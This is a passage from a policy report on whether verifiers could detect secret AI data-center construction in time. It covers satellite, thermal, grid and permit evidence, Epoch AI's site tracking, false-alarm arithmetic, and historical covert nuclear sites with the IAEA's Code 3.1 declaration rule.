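| Extension with new buildings: New Carlisle, forecast | About 670 days | 16 days | About 40 | 7.4 |

The very high ratios in the first column come from large clusters that finish a modest training run quickly, so the second column is the better guide to a race for the most capable model. By that measure, building a new site takes roughly five to eleven times as long as training on it, and converting an existing building takes between one and a half and three times as long.

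The New Carlisle extension is the least certain entry. Epoch AI assumes that the next 14 buildings will take as long as the first 16 did, 22 months from foundations to operation. It mentions foundations in May 2026 but describes the land as still bare in an image from early June, so the starting point is also uncertain by some weeks. An owner who adds chips inside a hall that already has power can finish in a quarter of those 22 months, as xAI did.

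The ratios of build time to training time will fall if construction keeps getting faster while runs get longer. If a typical new site took 16 months to build instead of 21, and a run took 145 days instead of 90, the ratio would drop from about seven to a little over three. The verifier would still have more time before training than during it. At a converted factory, the run would last longer than the refit, and the two together would take about nine months.

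## How visible a data center is while it is being built

A verifier has 16 months or more to notice a new site, but for much of that time the site looks like any other large building project. The parts that distinguish a data center, such as cooling units and rows of generators, usually go in late. Heat and heavy power use come later still, when the chips start running. Paperwork, suppliers and workers can provide earlier evidence, although a government that builds in secret controls much of the paperwork.

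| Evidence | What it can show | When | Works without the builder's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Cleared land, buildings, cooling units, generators, substations | From the first groundwork | Yes |
| Thermal images | Waste heat from working equipment | Mainly once the site runs | Yes |
| Grid data | Requests for power, then actual use | Requests years ahead, use once the site runs | Yes, but only with the utility's help or through espionage |
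| Permits | Address, owner, planned buildings and generators | Mostly before and during construction | No |
| Suppliers' records | Orders for cooling and electrical equipment | Often before groundwork | Yes, if suppliers or customs officials help |
| Workers and informants | Purpose, owner and schedule | Any stage | Yes |

### Optical images

Optical satellites photograph the ground in sunlight. How much an analyst can learn from the images depends on resolution, the width of ground each pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images every few days at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to spot cleared land or a new hall. The cooling fans at a Google data center in Omaha are 5.5 meters across, smaller than one of those pixels. In a commercial image with 30-centimeter pixels, each fan is about 18 pixels wide, so analysts can count them.

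According to the Federation of American Scientists, the visible work usually proceeds in this order: site clearing, layout of the hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and commissioning. An image of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned, but optical satellites can't see inside once the roof is on.

A data hall without its outdoor equipment is a large box with a flat, often pale roof. Trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse. Epoch AI identifies a modern AI data center by the combination of outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. But some data centers lack one of these features. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips, and Chinese operators often put substations inside buildings.

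Researchers disagree about how hard the cooling is to hide, but they are considering clusters of different sizes. When Epoch AI launched its database, it argued that an owner could hardly conceal the massive chillers that sites of hundreds of megawatts require. Scher and Thiergart, who are worried about clusters of 5,000 chips that draw about 6 MW each, expect that a state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling between an AI site and an ordinary data center. Both views could be correct, in which case optical images are much better at exposing one giant cluster than twenty small ones.

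Finding an unknown site is harder than following a known one. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts looked through images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Without a tip, they would have had to search a far larger area. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so imaging it once at the lowest commercial price, roughly $15 per square kilometer, would cost about $144 million.

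A government with its own satellites avoids that cost but still has to interpret the images. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of them look too generic. It describes automated searches as mostly conceptual so far.

### Ajman and Colossus

The federation tested what optical images add to public information about two sites. Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, planned a 100 MW site in Ajman with 20 halls. An image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Khazna did not announce the project until October, and nothing in the May image would have identified the site as a data center.

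On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, since it shows the outline of the site and a dark line that later images show to be a road.

The company's next claim does not match the images. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and images from late May and June still show work on the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

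In October 2024 Khazna expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. The builder overstated its progress, as a company seeking customers might, whereas a violator would be more likely to understate it. The same comparison would also expose an understatement, but only if somebody already knew where to look.

Photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis from 31 March 2025 showed 35 temporary gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The photographs were taken from an airplane on a flight arranged for the purpose, but the federation argues that satellite images could have shown the same thing. After complaints from the public, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It later obtained approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

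The federation also used the images to estimate the site's power supply. One substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, so the analyst assumed it had a similar capacity, which agreed with the utility's plans. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much rougher. They ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

Both sites were already publicly known, so the studies did not test whether an analyst could have found them. Their author had also worked on Epoch AI's satellite explorer, so the federation's support for Epoch AI's methods is less independent than it looks.

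### Heat and power

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. A cluster that draws 130 MW releases about 130 MW of heat into the surrounding air or water, whereas an empty hall releases almost none. Thermal images are therefore better evidence that a site has started running than that it is under construction.

In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the London company SatVu advertises heat images as proof that a data center has gone from construction to operation, but it does not test this claim. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* shows one such image, of a 700 MW site in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 meters. That site was used to mine bitcoin, which also produces a great deal of heat, so a hot building is not necessarily an AI data center.

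Commercial heat images this sharp have also been scarce. The camera on SatVu's first satellite failed, and the company then had no satellite in orbit for a time, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Its second satellite launched on 30 March 2026.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining them with inspections of suspect sites. But if the first heat appears when training begins, a violator with 500,000 H100s needs only 29 more days to finish the example run of 5×10^26 FLOP. Heat gives more warning on a campus that opens in stages, because the first working building can draw attention to the ones still under construction.

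Power requests can be an earlier sign of a data center, since a developer may ask the utility for power years before using it. Some grid operators publish these requests. MISO, which runs part of the American grid, reported new loads in 2024 that included many large data centers. In a rival country, a verifier would probably need the utility's help or a spy to obtain similar records.

Meter readings become useful only after the site starts drawing power. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten find no external power signature that distinguishes a small AI cluster from mid-size commercial customers with a continuous load, such as large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. A site that generates its own electricity may not show up in grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten see power data as a complement to images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

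According to Epoch AI, the data centers in its database typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, partly because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who had only a meter reading would therefore tend to underestimate the size of the cluster.

### Permits, suppliers and people

Permits can reveal a lot about an open project. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, although Epoch AI finds this less reliable at the largest AI sites. But the builder supplies the information, plans change, and some authorities don't publish the documents. Permits are least useful for detecting a secret government project, which can skip them.

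Suppliers often know about a project before anyone clears the land. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes finding undeclared data centers by monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run them. There seems to be no public test of this method on a concealed site.

Comparing countries' customs records can reveal signs of smuggling, as it has for AI servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. Governments could compare records of chillers or transformers in the same way. The method misses equipment that never crosses a border. It can also be slow, as Epoch AI published its analysis in September 2026, almost nine months after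 the end of the period it covers.

People with knowledge of a project can reveal its purpose, which is hard to establish from outside. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report about a planned site of roughly 1 GW in Ulanqab. Bloomberg's sources named DeepSeek as the company behind the site and expected it to be partly running in late 2027 or early 2028, at least a year after the first reports. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has finished a 1 GW site and switched on part of it.

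Satellite analysts know less about another site in the same region as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has 221 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. It names ByteDance only as a possible owner of the chips, while insiders would know who owns them.

Unnamed sources can be mistaken, however, and someone may plant a false story. Telling a journalist about a commercial project is also much safer than exposing a state secret. These Chinese examples show that news can get out of a country with little press freedom, but not how often it would get out of a closed military program.

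### What Epoch AI's tracking achieves

Epoch AI has the most detailed public database of AI data centers. It estimates that the database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at its launch in November 2025 and 44 percent, across 86 sites, by 16 September 2026. Its estimate for 6 November was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. The database has since grown to 96 sites, most of them in the United States.

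Analysts often find data centers through announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases, then use images to date the construction and measure the site. Some discoveries are accidental. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, for example, analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

To estimate a site's power, analysts count its cooling units and apply a simple formula:

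IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers. A statistical model estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and fans. At the Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

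Some estimates are less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. The model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values such as estimates from chip counts, but the researchers used those values to adjust the model, so this is not a fully independent test. They think an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

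Errors can be larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. At a secret site, analysts might have no permit or company statement to help them catch such a mistake.

An error of a factor of two in the estimated number of chips matters for the timing test. If analysts estimate that a site can hold 100,000 H100s, the true number could be anywhere from 50,000 to 200,000. The example run would take 145 days on 100,000 H100s, but across that range it could take anywhere from 72 to 290 days. Analysts could be confident that they had found a large cluster and still have little idea how soon it could finish a forbidden run.

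### The test at Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a useful test of these methods outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates land clearing to 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony, and finds the first AI building in operation by 11 June 2025. Those 20 months are close to the American median for a new site.

Satellite images of the fans gave evidence that the data center was operating. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so spinning blades leave colored smears in the image. Epoch AI saw these smears on some of the cooling towers. In March 2026 it also saw water vapor above the first building, and in May it saw cars parked outside another building and smears on that building's fans. By August, three AI buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

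Epoch AI checked its estimates in several ways for its November 2026 study of the site. Cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet running, suggested a capacity of 286 MW. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article about the study. The three figures agree fairly well, given that an owner may install spare capacity in some systems and not others.

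Computing power was harder to establish than electricity, because it depends on the type of chip. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100e, while Colossus 2, with newer Nvidia chips, has about 0.85. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e rather than 81,000. Epoch AI inferred the chip type partly from Huawei's sales, an approach that would be unreliable for a secret site using smuggled chips.

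An analyst could have learned little from the groundwork, because crews cleared three zones at the same time but only two of them later received enough cooling for AI. Epoch AI's next dated observation after the ceremony is from 24 February 2025. The shell of the first AI building was complete by then, and the building was running within 107 days.

More frequent images might have given earlier warning. The page lists seven high-resolution images, with a gap of almost nine months between June 2025 and March 2026. xAI says it built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days, so a project that fast could start and finish within such a gap. Free Sentinel-2 images can fill some gaps, but they are not detailed enough to identify cooling fans.

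Epoch AI says its estimate relied partly on company disclosures, a reported occupancy rate for the racks and a local government notice about another building's completion, although Xataka describes the estimate as based on satellite images rather than official data. Huawei had also announced the site. Horinger therefore shows that outsiders can measure a large Chinese data center when they know its location, but not whether they could have found a hidden one.

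### What the missing share means

Epoch AI's database leaves out about 55 percent of the world's AI computing power, partly because the researchers focus mainly on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and have had limited time to look outside the United States. The share the database covers rose from 15 to 44 percent in less than a year, which suggests that many of the missing sites had just not been examined yet. The 55 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much computing power is in secret places.

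A secret site might be much less likely to be discovered than an ordinary company's, so 45 percent coverage does not give researchers a 45 percent chance of finding it. Owners announced many of the sites in the database, and local authorities published documents about others, but a violator would try to avoid both.

The missing share is large enough to hide a covert cluster. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power to China by the end of 2025. Even if the database covered 78 percent of the total, the top of its confidence interval, the missing 22 percent would be about seven times the smuggled share. A verifier would have to account for most of the missing chips individually before using the database to rule out a secret cluster.

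Governments have classified sensors and human sources that researchers using public sources lack, and they can send satellites over the same site more often. Epoch AI's results are best treated as a minimum for what governments can learn about projects that aren't concealed, and as weak evidence about those that are.

### Underground, military and industrial sites

A builder who goes underground still has to excavate, bring in power and remove heat. Optical satellite images may show the excavation but not what happens below it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that specialized sensing can help confirm a suspected underground facility, but they don't consider it a way to search a whole country, so analysts would first need another reason to look at a particular place.

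The purpose of a military site can be hard to determine even when the site is easy to see. Fences, guards and restricted access would be suspicious at a commercial warehouse but are ordinary at a military base. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may refuse inspections of data centers that run classified networks. Other states might then watch a large building go up for two years without learning what was inside.

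Industrial sites have innocent reasons for heavy power use and outdoor cooling. Even if analysts correctly identified a data center at such a site, it might have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than 20 percent of data centers' power use. A search for large data centers would therefore turn up many lawful ones.

### One secret site among 1,000

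Suppose a country has 1,000 large building projects, one of which is a secret AI site. Suppose also that analysts have a method that flags a secret site 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 2 percent of the time. These rates are invented, but 1,000 projects is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which excludes factories and other large buildings.

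On average, the method flags 0.9 secret sites and 20 innocent ones. The chance that any flagged site is the real one is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.02) ≈ 4 percent

If the method never missed a secret site, the chance that a flagged site is secret would rise only from 4.3 to 4.8 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 1 percent would raise it from 4.3 to 8.3 percent.

A 4 percent chance still helps analysts decide where to look next. They have narrowed 1,000 projects to about 21, few enough to photograph at high resolution or investigate through suppliers and informants. But a government that publicly accused all 21 owners would be wrong about at least 20 of them.

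Analysts might find a second piece of evidence at one flagged site that is 50 times as likely at a real secret site as at an innocent one. An insider's report might be this strong if such reports came from half of real sites and 1 percent of innocent ones. The odds that the site is real would then rise from about 1:22 to a little over 2:1, or a probability of 69 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates. The highest rate might apply when analysts have only images of groundwork, and the lowest when they can examine the finished outdoor equipment and the supply records.

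| False-alarm rate | Sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is real | After the second piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 301 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 2% | 21 | 4% | 69% |
| 0.2% | 3 | 31% | 96% |

Waiting for the cooling equipment would therefore make an accusation much more credible, but it would also use up most of the construction window.

The second piece of evidence raises the chance to 69 percent only if it is independent of the first. An ordinary cloud data center also has chillers, generators and a substation, which its owner must have ordered from suppliers. If that equipment caused a false alarm in the satellite images, the suppliers' records would probably be misleading for the same reason. Suppose such records were only five times as likely for a secret AI site as for an innocent site the analysts had already flagged. The chance would then rise from 4 percent to 18 percent.

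If analysts found no insider, the chance that the site is secret would fall only from about 4 to 2 percent, because at the rates assumed above, half of real secret sites would produce no report. Even at 69 percent, nearly one accusation in three would be false. To reach 95 percent, analysts would need another independent clue that is eight or nine times as likely at a real secret site as at an innocent one.

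## Whether past secret weapons sites were found before completion

A state that hides an AI site would probably behave more like a secret weapons builder than like a cloud company. Outsiders discovered four of six well-documented secret weapons sites before they began full operation and missed the other two. Five of the sites were nuclear, and the sixth was a radar that broke an arms control treaty.

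Four of the nuclear sites were plants for enriching uranium, or raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors need a share of a few percent, while bombs generally need about 90 percent. The second column gives the start of construction, and the third gives the earliest outside knowledge of the site that has been made public. Intelligence services may have known more, or known it sooner.

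| Site | Building began | First outside knowledge | Public disclosure | First operation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | About 1979 | July 1983 | By August 1983 | Never (expected in 1987) | Moscow stopped work in 1987 and admitted the breach in 1989 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | By 2002 | 2002 or earlier | 2002 | February 2007 | Iran expanded it under inspection |
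| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | Several years before 2009 | September 2009 | After June 2011 | Iran finished it under inspection |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Building seen in 2005 or 2006, identified in spring 2007 | April 2008 | Never | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| Tarmiya enrichment plant, Iraq | 1987 (contract) | Purpose recognized in mid-1991 | July 1991 | By January 1991, in part | American aircraft bombed it in 1991 |
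| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010 | November 2010 | November 2010, by North Korea's account | North Korea kept it |

### The sites that outsiders found

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. A large radar deep inside a country could guide such a defense, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk stood almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

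An American satellite photographed the Soviet radar in July 1983. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (5 August 1983) attributes the discovery to a routine sweep, so there may have been no tip. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) says construction began a decade before the Soviet Union admitted the violation, which would mean the radar went unnoticed for nearly four years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* describes a ten-story structure that was due to start operating in 1987.

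The radar's position and direction alone broke the treaty, so the United States did not have to prove what the radar was for. Soviet officials still disputed the charge and said the radar was for tracking objects in space. They halted construction in October 1987 and later offered to dismantle the radar if Washington agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In 1988, American negotiators made progress in other arms talks depend on the radar, according to Asia Times. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989, more than six years after the first image.

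The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argues that the treaty's drafters wrote it to make cheating apparent long before it mattered militarily. The satellite gave about four years' notice, but the two governments argued for longer than that, and the radar stayed unfinished only because Moscow chose to stop building it.

American intelligence found the building that housed Syria's Al Kibar reactor well before identifying it as a reactor. By 2003, according to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials judged that contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know where it was taking place. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts searched images of the area and found a large building near the Euphrates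 whose exterior was already complete.

Nothing about the building's exterior revealed a reactor. The builders had put it in a canyon and added thin walls and a false roof to hide an outline that resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts saw no large electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system. In spring 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs from inside and outside the building, some of which showed the reactor vessel under construction. The Americans matched the windows, doors and wall holes in the photographs with those in the satellite images, confirming that both showed the same building.

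This evidence arrived about six years into construction. By early August 2007 the reactor needed no more visible work, and Israel bombed it on 6 September, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel. Even then, the American officials had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had not found the other parts of one, such as a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel.

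Iranian exiles revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, according to Defaiya's *IAEA* (2009). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2010) reported that the main plant started operating in February 2007, more than four years later, although Iran had suspended enrichment for part of that time.

American, French and British intelligence had also known about Iran's second plant, Fordow, for several years before it was exposed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*. Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and the three governments announced its existence four days later. Inspectors visited in October and found the plant at an advanced stage of construction. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but none had been installed (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards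 Agreement* (2009)).

Several governments had already given the IAEA detailed information on Fordow's design, and inspectors found that the information matched the plant. Satellites can't photograph the inside of a tunnel, so at least one of those governments probably had a human source or stolen documents. Iran continued the project after it was exposed, and in June 2011 announced it would move its production of 20 percent enriched uranium to Fordow, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to start enrichment at Fordow* (2011). American aircraft bombed Fordow and Natanz in June 2025.

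### The sites that outsiders missed

Iraq's nuclear program is a reason to doubt that electricity use would reveal a secret AI cluster. Iraqi engineers used electromagnetic separation, in which a strong magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land apart from the heavier ones. The method uses a lot of power, so intelligence agencies had always assumed they would detect such a project early, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. American and Soviet experts also doubted that anyone would use a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

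The main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had a 175 MW substation, enough to supply about 135,000 H100s at the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier. Yet during the 1991 Gulf War, analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraqi sites after the war. Its power arrived through an underground line, and it had neither the usual multiple fences nor air defenses, because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider this enrichment method "a major prewar intelligence error".

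An American pilot on another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building. Reconnaissance later showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it, and the coalition then destroyed the site without knowing what it was for. By then, eight of the 70 separators planned for the main hall were running.

Inspectors who reached Tarmiya in May 1991 noticed an electrical load far too large for the transformer factory that Iraq had declared (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). At about the same time, a defector said he had worked as an engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets. Veterans of the wartime American program then examined the inspectors' photographs and recognized the layout. Iraq declared the program on 7 July 1991, after inspectors chased and photographed a convoy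 of nearly 100 trucks carrying the equipment.

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons work while employing an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers on its nuclear program. A large staff includes many possible informants, but under a violent dictatorship none of them may dare to talk. The IAEA visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha twice a year before the 1991 Gulf War but saw only the declared facilities, which took up little more than a quarter of the site.

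Iraq was equally careful about its purchases. It ordered crude iron castings for its magnets from European foundries, in the name of its state electricity company, and machined them in Iraq. The main equipment was not on international export control lists (Albright, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, 1997). Another Iraqi nuclear site, Furat, was never attacked because allied planners thought it was a general industrial plant (Reuters, *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says*, 1991).

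North Korea hid an enrichment hall inside a complex that foreign analysts had watched for years. In April 2009 it expelled international inspectors from Yongbyon and began gutting a building there that had produced fuel rods. On 12 November 2010 it showed the new hall to three visitors from Stanford University, including the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, who had been inside the building in February 2008. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he was astonished to find about 2,000 centrifuges where he had expected a few small groups at most. His hosts said they had finished the hall days earlier, after about 19 months of work.

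According to *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012), the building looked unchanged in a satellite image from June 2009. It later got a bright blue roof, but the new roof didn't show what was inside.

Elsewhere in the same complex, North Korea was building a reactor on open ground. Its chief engineer said construction began on 31 July 2010, and the first public satellite image that suggested a reactor appeared about three months later, on 4 November. Outside analysts spotted this new building much faster than a refit at the same place, even though the refit had begun 15 months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea was willing to show visitors the reactor and may not have tried to hide it.

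### What made the difference

New construction made a site easier to notice but did not reveal its purpose. Krasnoyarsk and Al Kibar were new buildings, and satellites found both. Tarmiya was also new, but analysts misread its purpose. Fordow may have started in an existing tunnel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, yet foreign intelligence services discovered it. A verifier should still expect a refit to be harder to find, since nobody is known to have noticed the clearest example, the Yongbyon hall.

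Human sources did more to establish what the buildings were. Exiles exposed Natanz, photographs from the ground identified the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar, and a defector helped inspectors understand Tarmiya. Krasnoyarsk is the exception, because a radar's shape and direction reveal a good deal about its function. A data center's function, like Al Kibar's, is harder to tell from the outside, especially if its owner hides the cooling equipment.

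Suspicion helped only when it was fairly specific. The tip about Dayr az Zawr gave analysts a region to search. North Korea's announcement in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded did not lead anyone to the hall at Yongbyon. Journalists had speculated about secret work in Iraq for years, and the inspectors who arrived in 1991 correctly suspected that Iraq was enriching uranium, but they were looking for centrifuges, which was the wrong method.

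These cases also give a very rough monthly discovery rate. Outsiders took about 45 months to notice Krasnoyarsk and about 54 to notice the building at Al Kibar. They failed to recognize Tarmiya during roughly 42 months before the war and the Yongbyon hall during 19 months. The total is two discoveries in 160 months, or 1.25 percent a month, which would give a 20 percent chance of discovery over an 18-month build.

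The estimate leaves out the two Iranian plants because the dates of building work or first detection are too vague. If we assume outsiders discovered each after two years of work, including them brings the total to four discoveries in 208 months. That is 1.9 percent a month, or a 29 percent chance of discovery over 18 months. The monthly rate is close to the 2 percent assumed earlier for a careful builder. Six cases are too few for a precise figure, and satellites now photograph the ground far more often than in 1983. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the more optimistic rate of 10 percent a month for a determined state.

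The calculation leaves out sites that nobody ever found. Milonopoulos and colleagues infer that North Korea had at least one such site, a smaller enrichment plant, because the Yongbyon hall could not have been ready when the country announced its success in 2009. Iraq's program might also be missing from the record if Iraq had not lost a war and had to admit inspectors. The record is four discoveries out of six known sites, but it would be four out of ten if four other sites remain secret. Governments may also have made discoveries that they never announced, which would raise the figure.

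### The notification rule for nuclear plants

Code 3.1, a nuclear safeguards rule, is the existing rule closest to a ban on secret AI construction. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, with technical annexes on how it works in practice. Code 3.1, in those annexes, sets the deadline for submitting a new plant's design information to the IAEA. This information describes the plant's purpose, layout and equipment, and inspectors then check it against the building. At Fordow, they examined every area, photographed the pipework and took samples to look for traces of uranium.

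The original version of Code 3.1 required states to provide design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore lawfully build almost an entire plant without telling anyone. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's board called for a stricter version. Under this modified code, a state has to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it or authorizes construction, and send more information as the design develops.

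The difference between the original and modified rules would also matter for AI. If starting the chips replaced receiving nuclear material as the trigger, the original rule would have required notice 180 days before the chips started. Abilene's first building took 483 days, so notice would have been due 303 days after land clearing. The modified rule would have required it before anyone cleared the land. Colossus 1 took only 131 days, so even the original rule would have required notice 49 days before work began.

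Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 and stopped applying it in March 2007. Under the original version, Iran could argue that it had declared Fordow early. It planned to open the plant in 2011. If uranium had arrived on the first day of that year, the deadline for declaring the plant would have been 5 July 2010, more than nine months after Iran's letter of September 2009.

The IAEA replied that the modified code was still in force. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* explains that Iran had made a binding agreement with the IAEA and could change it only with the IAEA's consent. On this view, it hardly matters when digging began. Iran said it had started the plant in the second half of 2007, and the IAEA concluded that failing to report it for two years after that was inconsistent with Iran's obligations.

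For anyone who accepted Iran's right to withdraw, however, whether Iran had committed a breach depended on the start date. A decision to build before Iran withdrew in March 2007 would have been a breach under either interpretation. The IAEA had satellite images of work at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, but the early work may have been for an ordinary military tunnel. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security put the start of the enrichment plant between 10 June 2006 and 17 June 2007. That range includes March 2007, so the images could not show whether the plant was started before the withdrawal. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) relays an official Iranian statement that put the start even later, in 2008.

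A rule that requires builders to declare a site once they decide to build it is hard for outsiders to enforce, because only the builder knows when it made the decision. Inspectors therefore asked to see Fordow's original drawings and to interview its project manager. A future agreement could reduce the problem by also requiring a declaration no later than a visible event, such as land clearing.

Code 3.1 did not lead to the discovery of Fordow or Al Kibar, since neither government reported its site in time. It was useful in the dispute afterwards. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building at Al Kibar was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. The agency did not have to show that Syria wanted a bomb, a point on which American officials had little confidence. But its conclusion came almost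 four years after the bombing. The agency complained that it had not received the information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

### How far the comparison holds

Most of these sites could not have produced a weapon as soon as construction ended. Tarmiya was already partly running in January 1991, but Albright estimates that it would not have made its first 15 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium before 1992, or before 1993 if Iraq had to start from natural uranium. Governments that discover an enrichment plant late may therefore still have a year or more to respond, but a violator with 500,000 H100s could finish the example training run in 29 days.

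The gap is narrower for a good centrifuge plant. Hecker estimated that the Yongbyon hall could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea reconfigured it. At that rate, making the 15 kilograms needed for one bomb would take about four and a half months, although getting so many centrifuges to work together usually takes much longer. North Korea would also have needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, whereas a trained model needs no comparable step.

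Data centers are also far more common than enrichment plants, with hundreds above 10 MW worldwide. An undeclared reactor is probably a breach, but a data center that an analyst correctly identifies is probably lawful unless the agreement requires owners to declare them all.

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence that is hard to remove. Syria demolished the remains of Al Kibar, carted away equipment and buried the site, yet inspectors still found uranium particles there nine months after the bombing. A training run leaves records on computers, which the owner can erase or take elsewhere, so evidence that a cluster broke a limit on training may disappear much faster than the building would.

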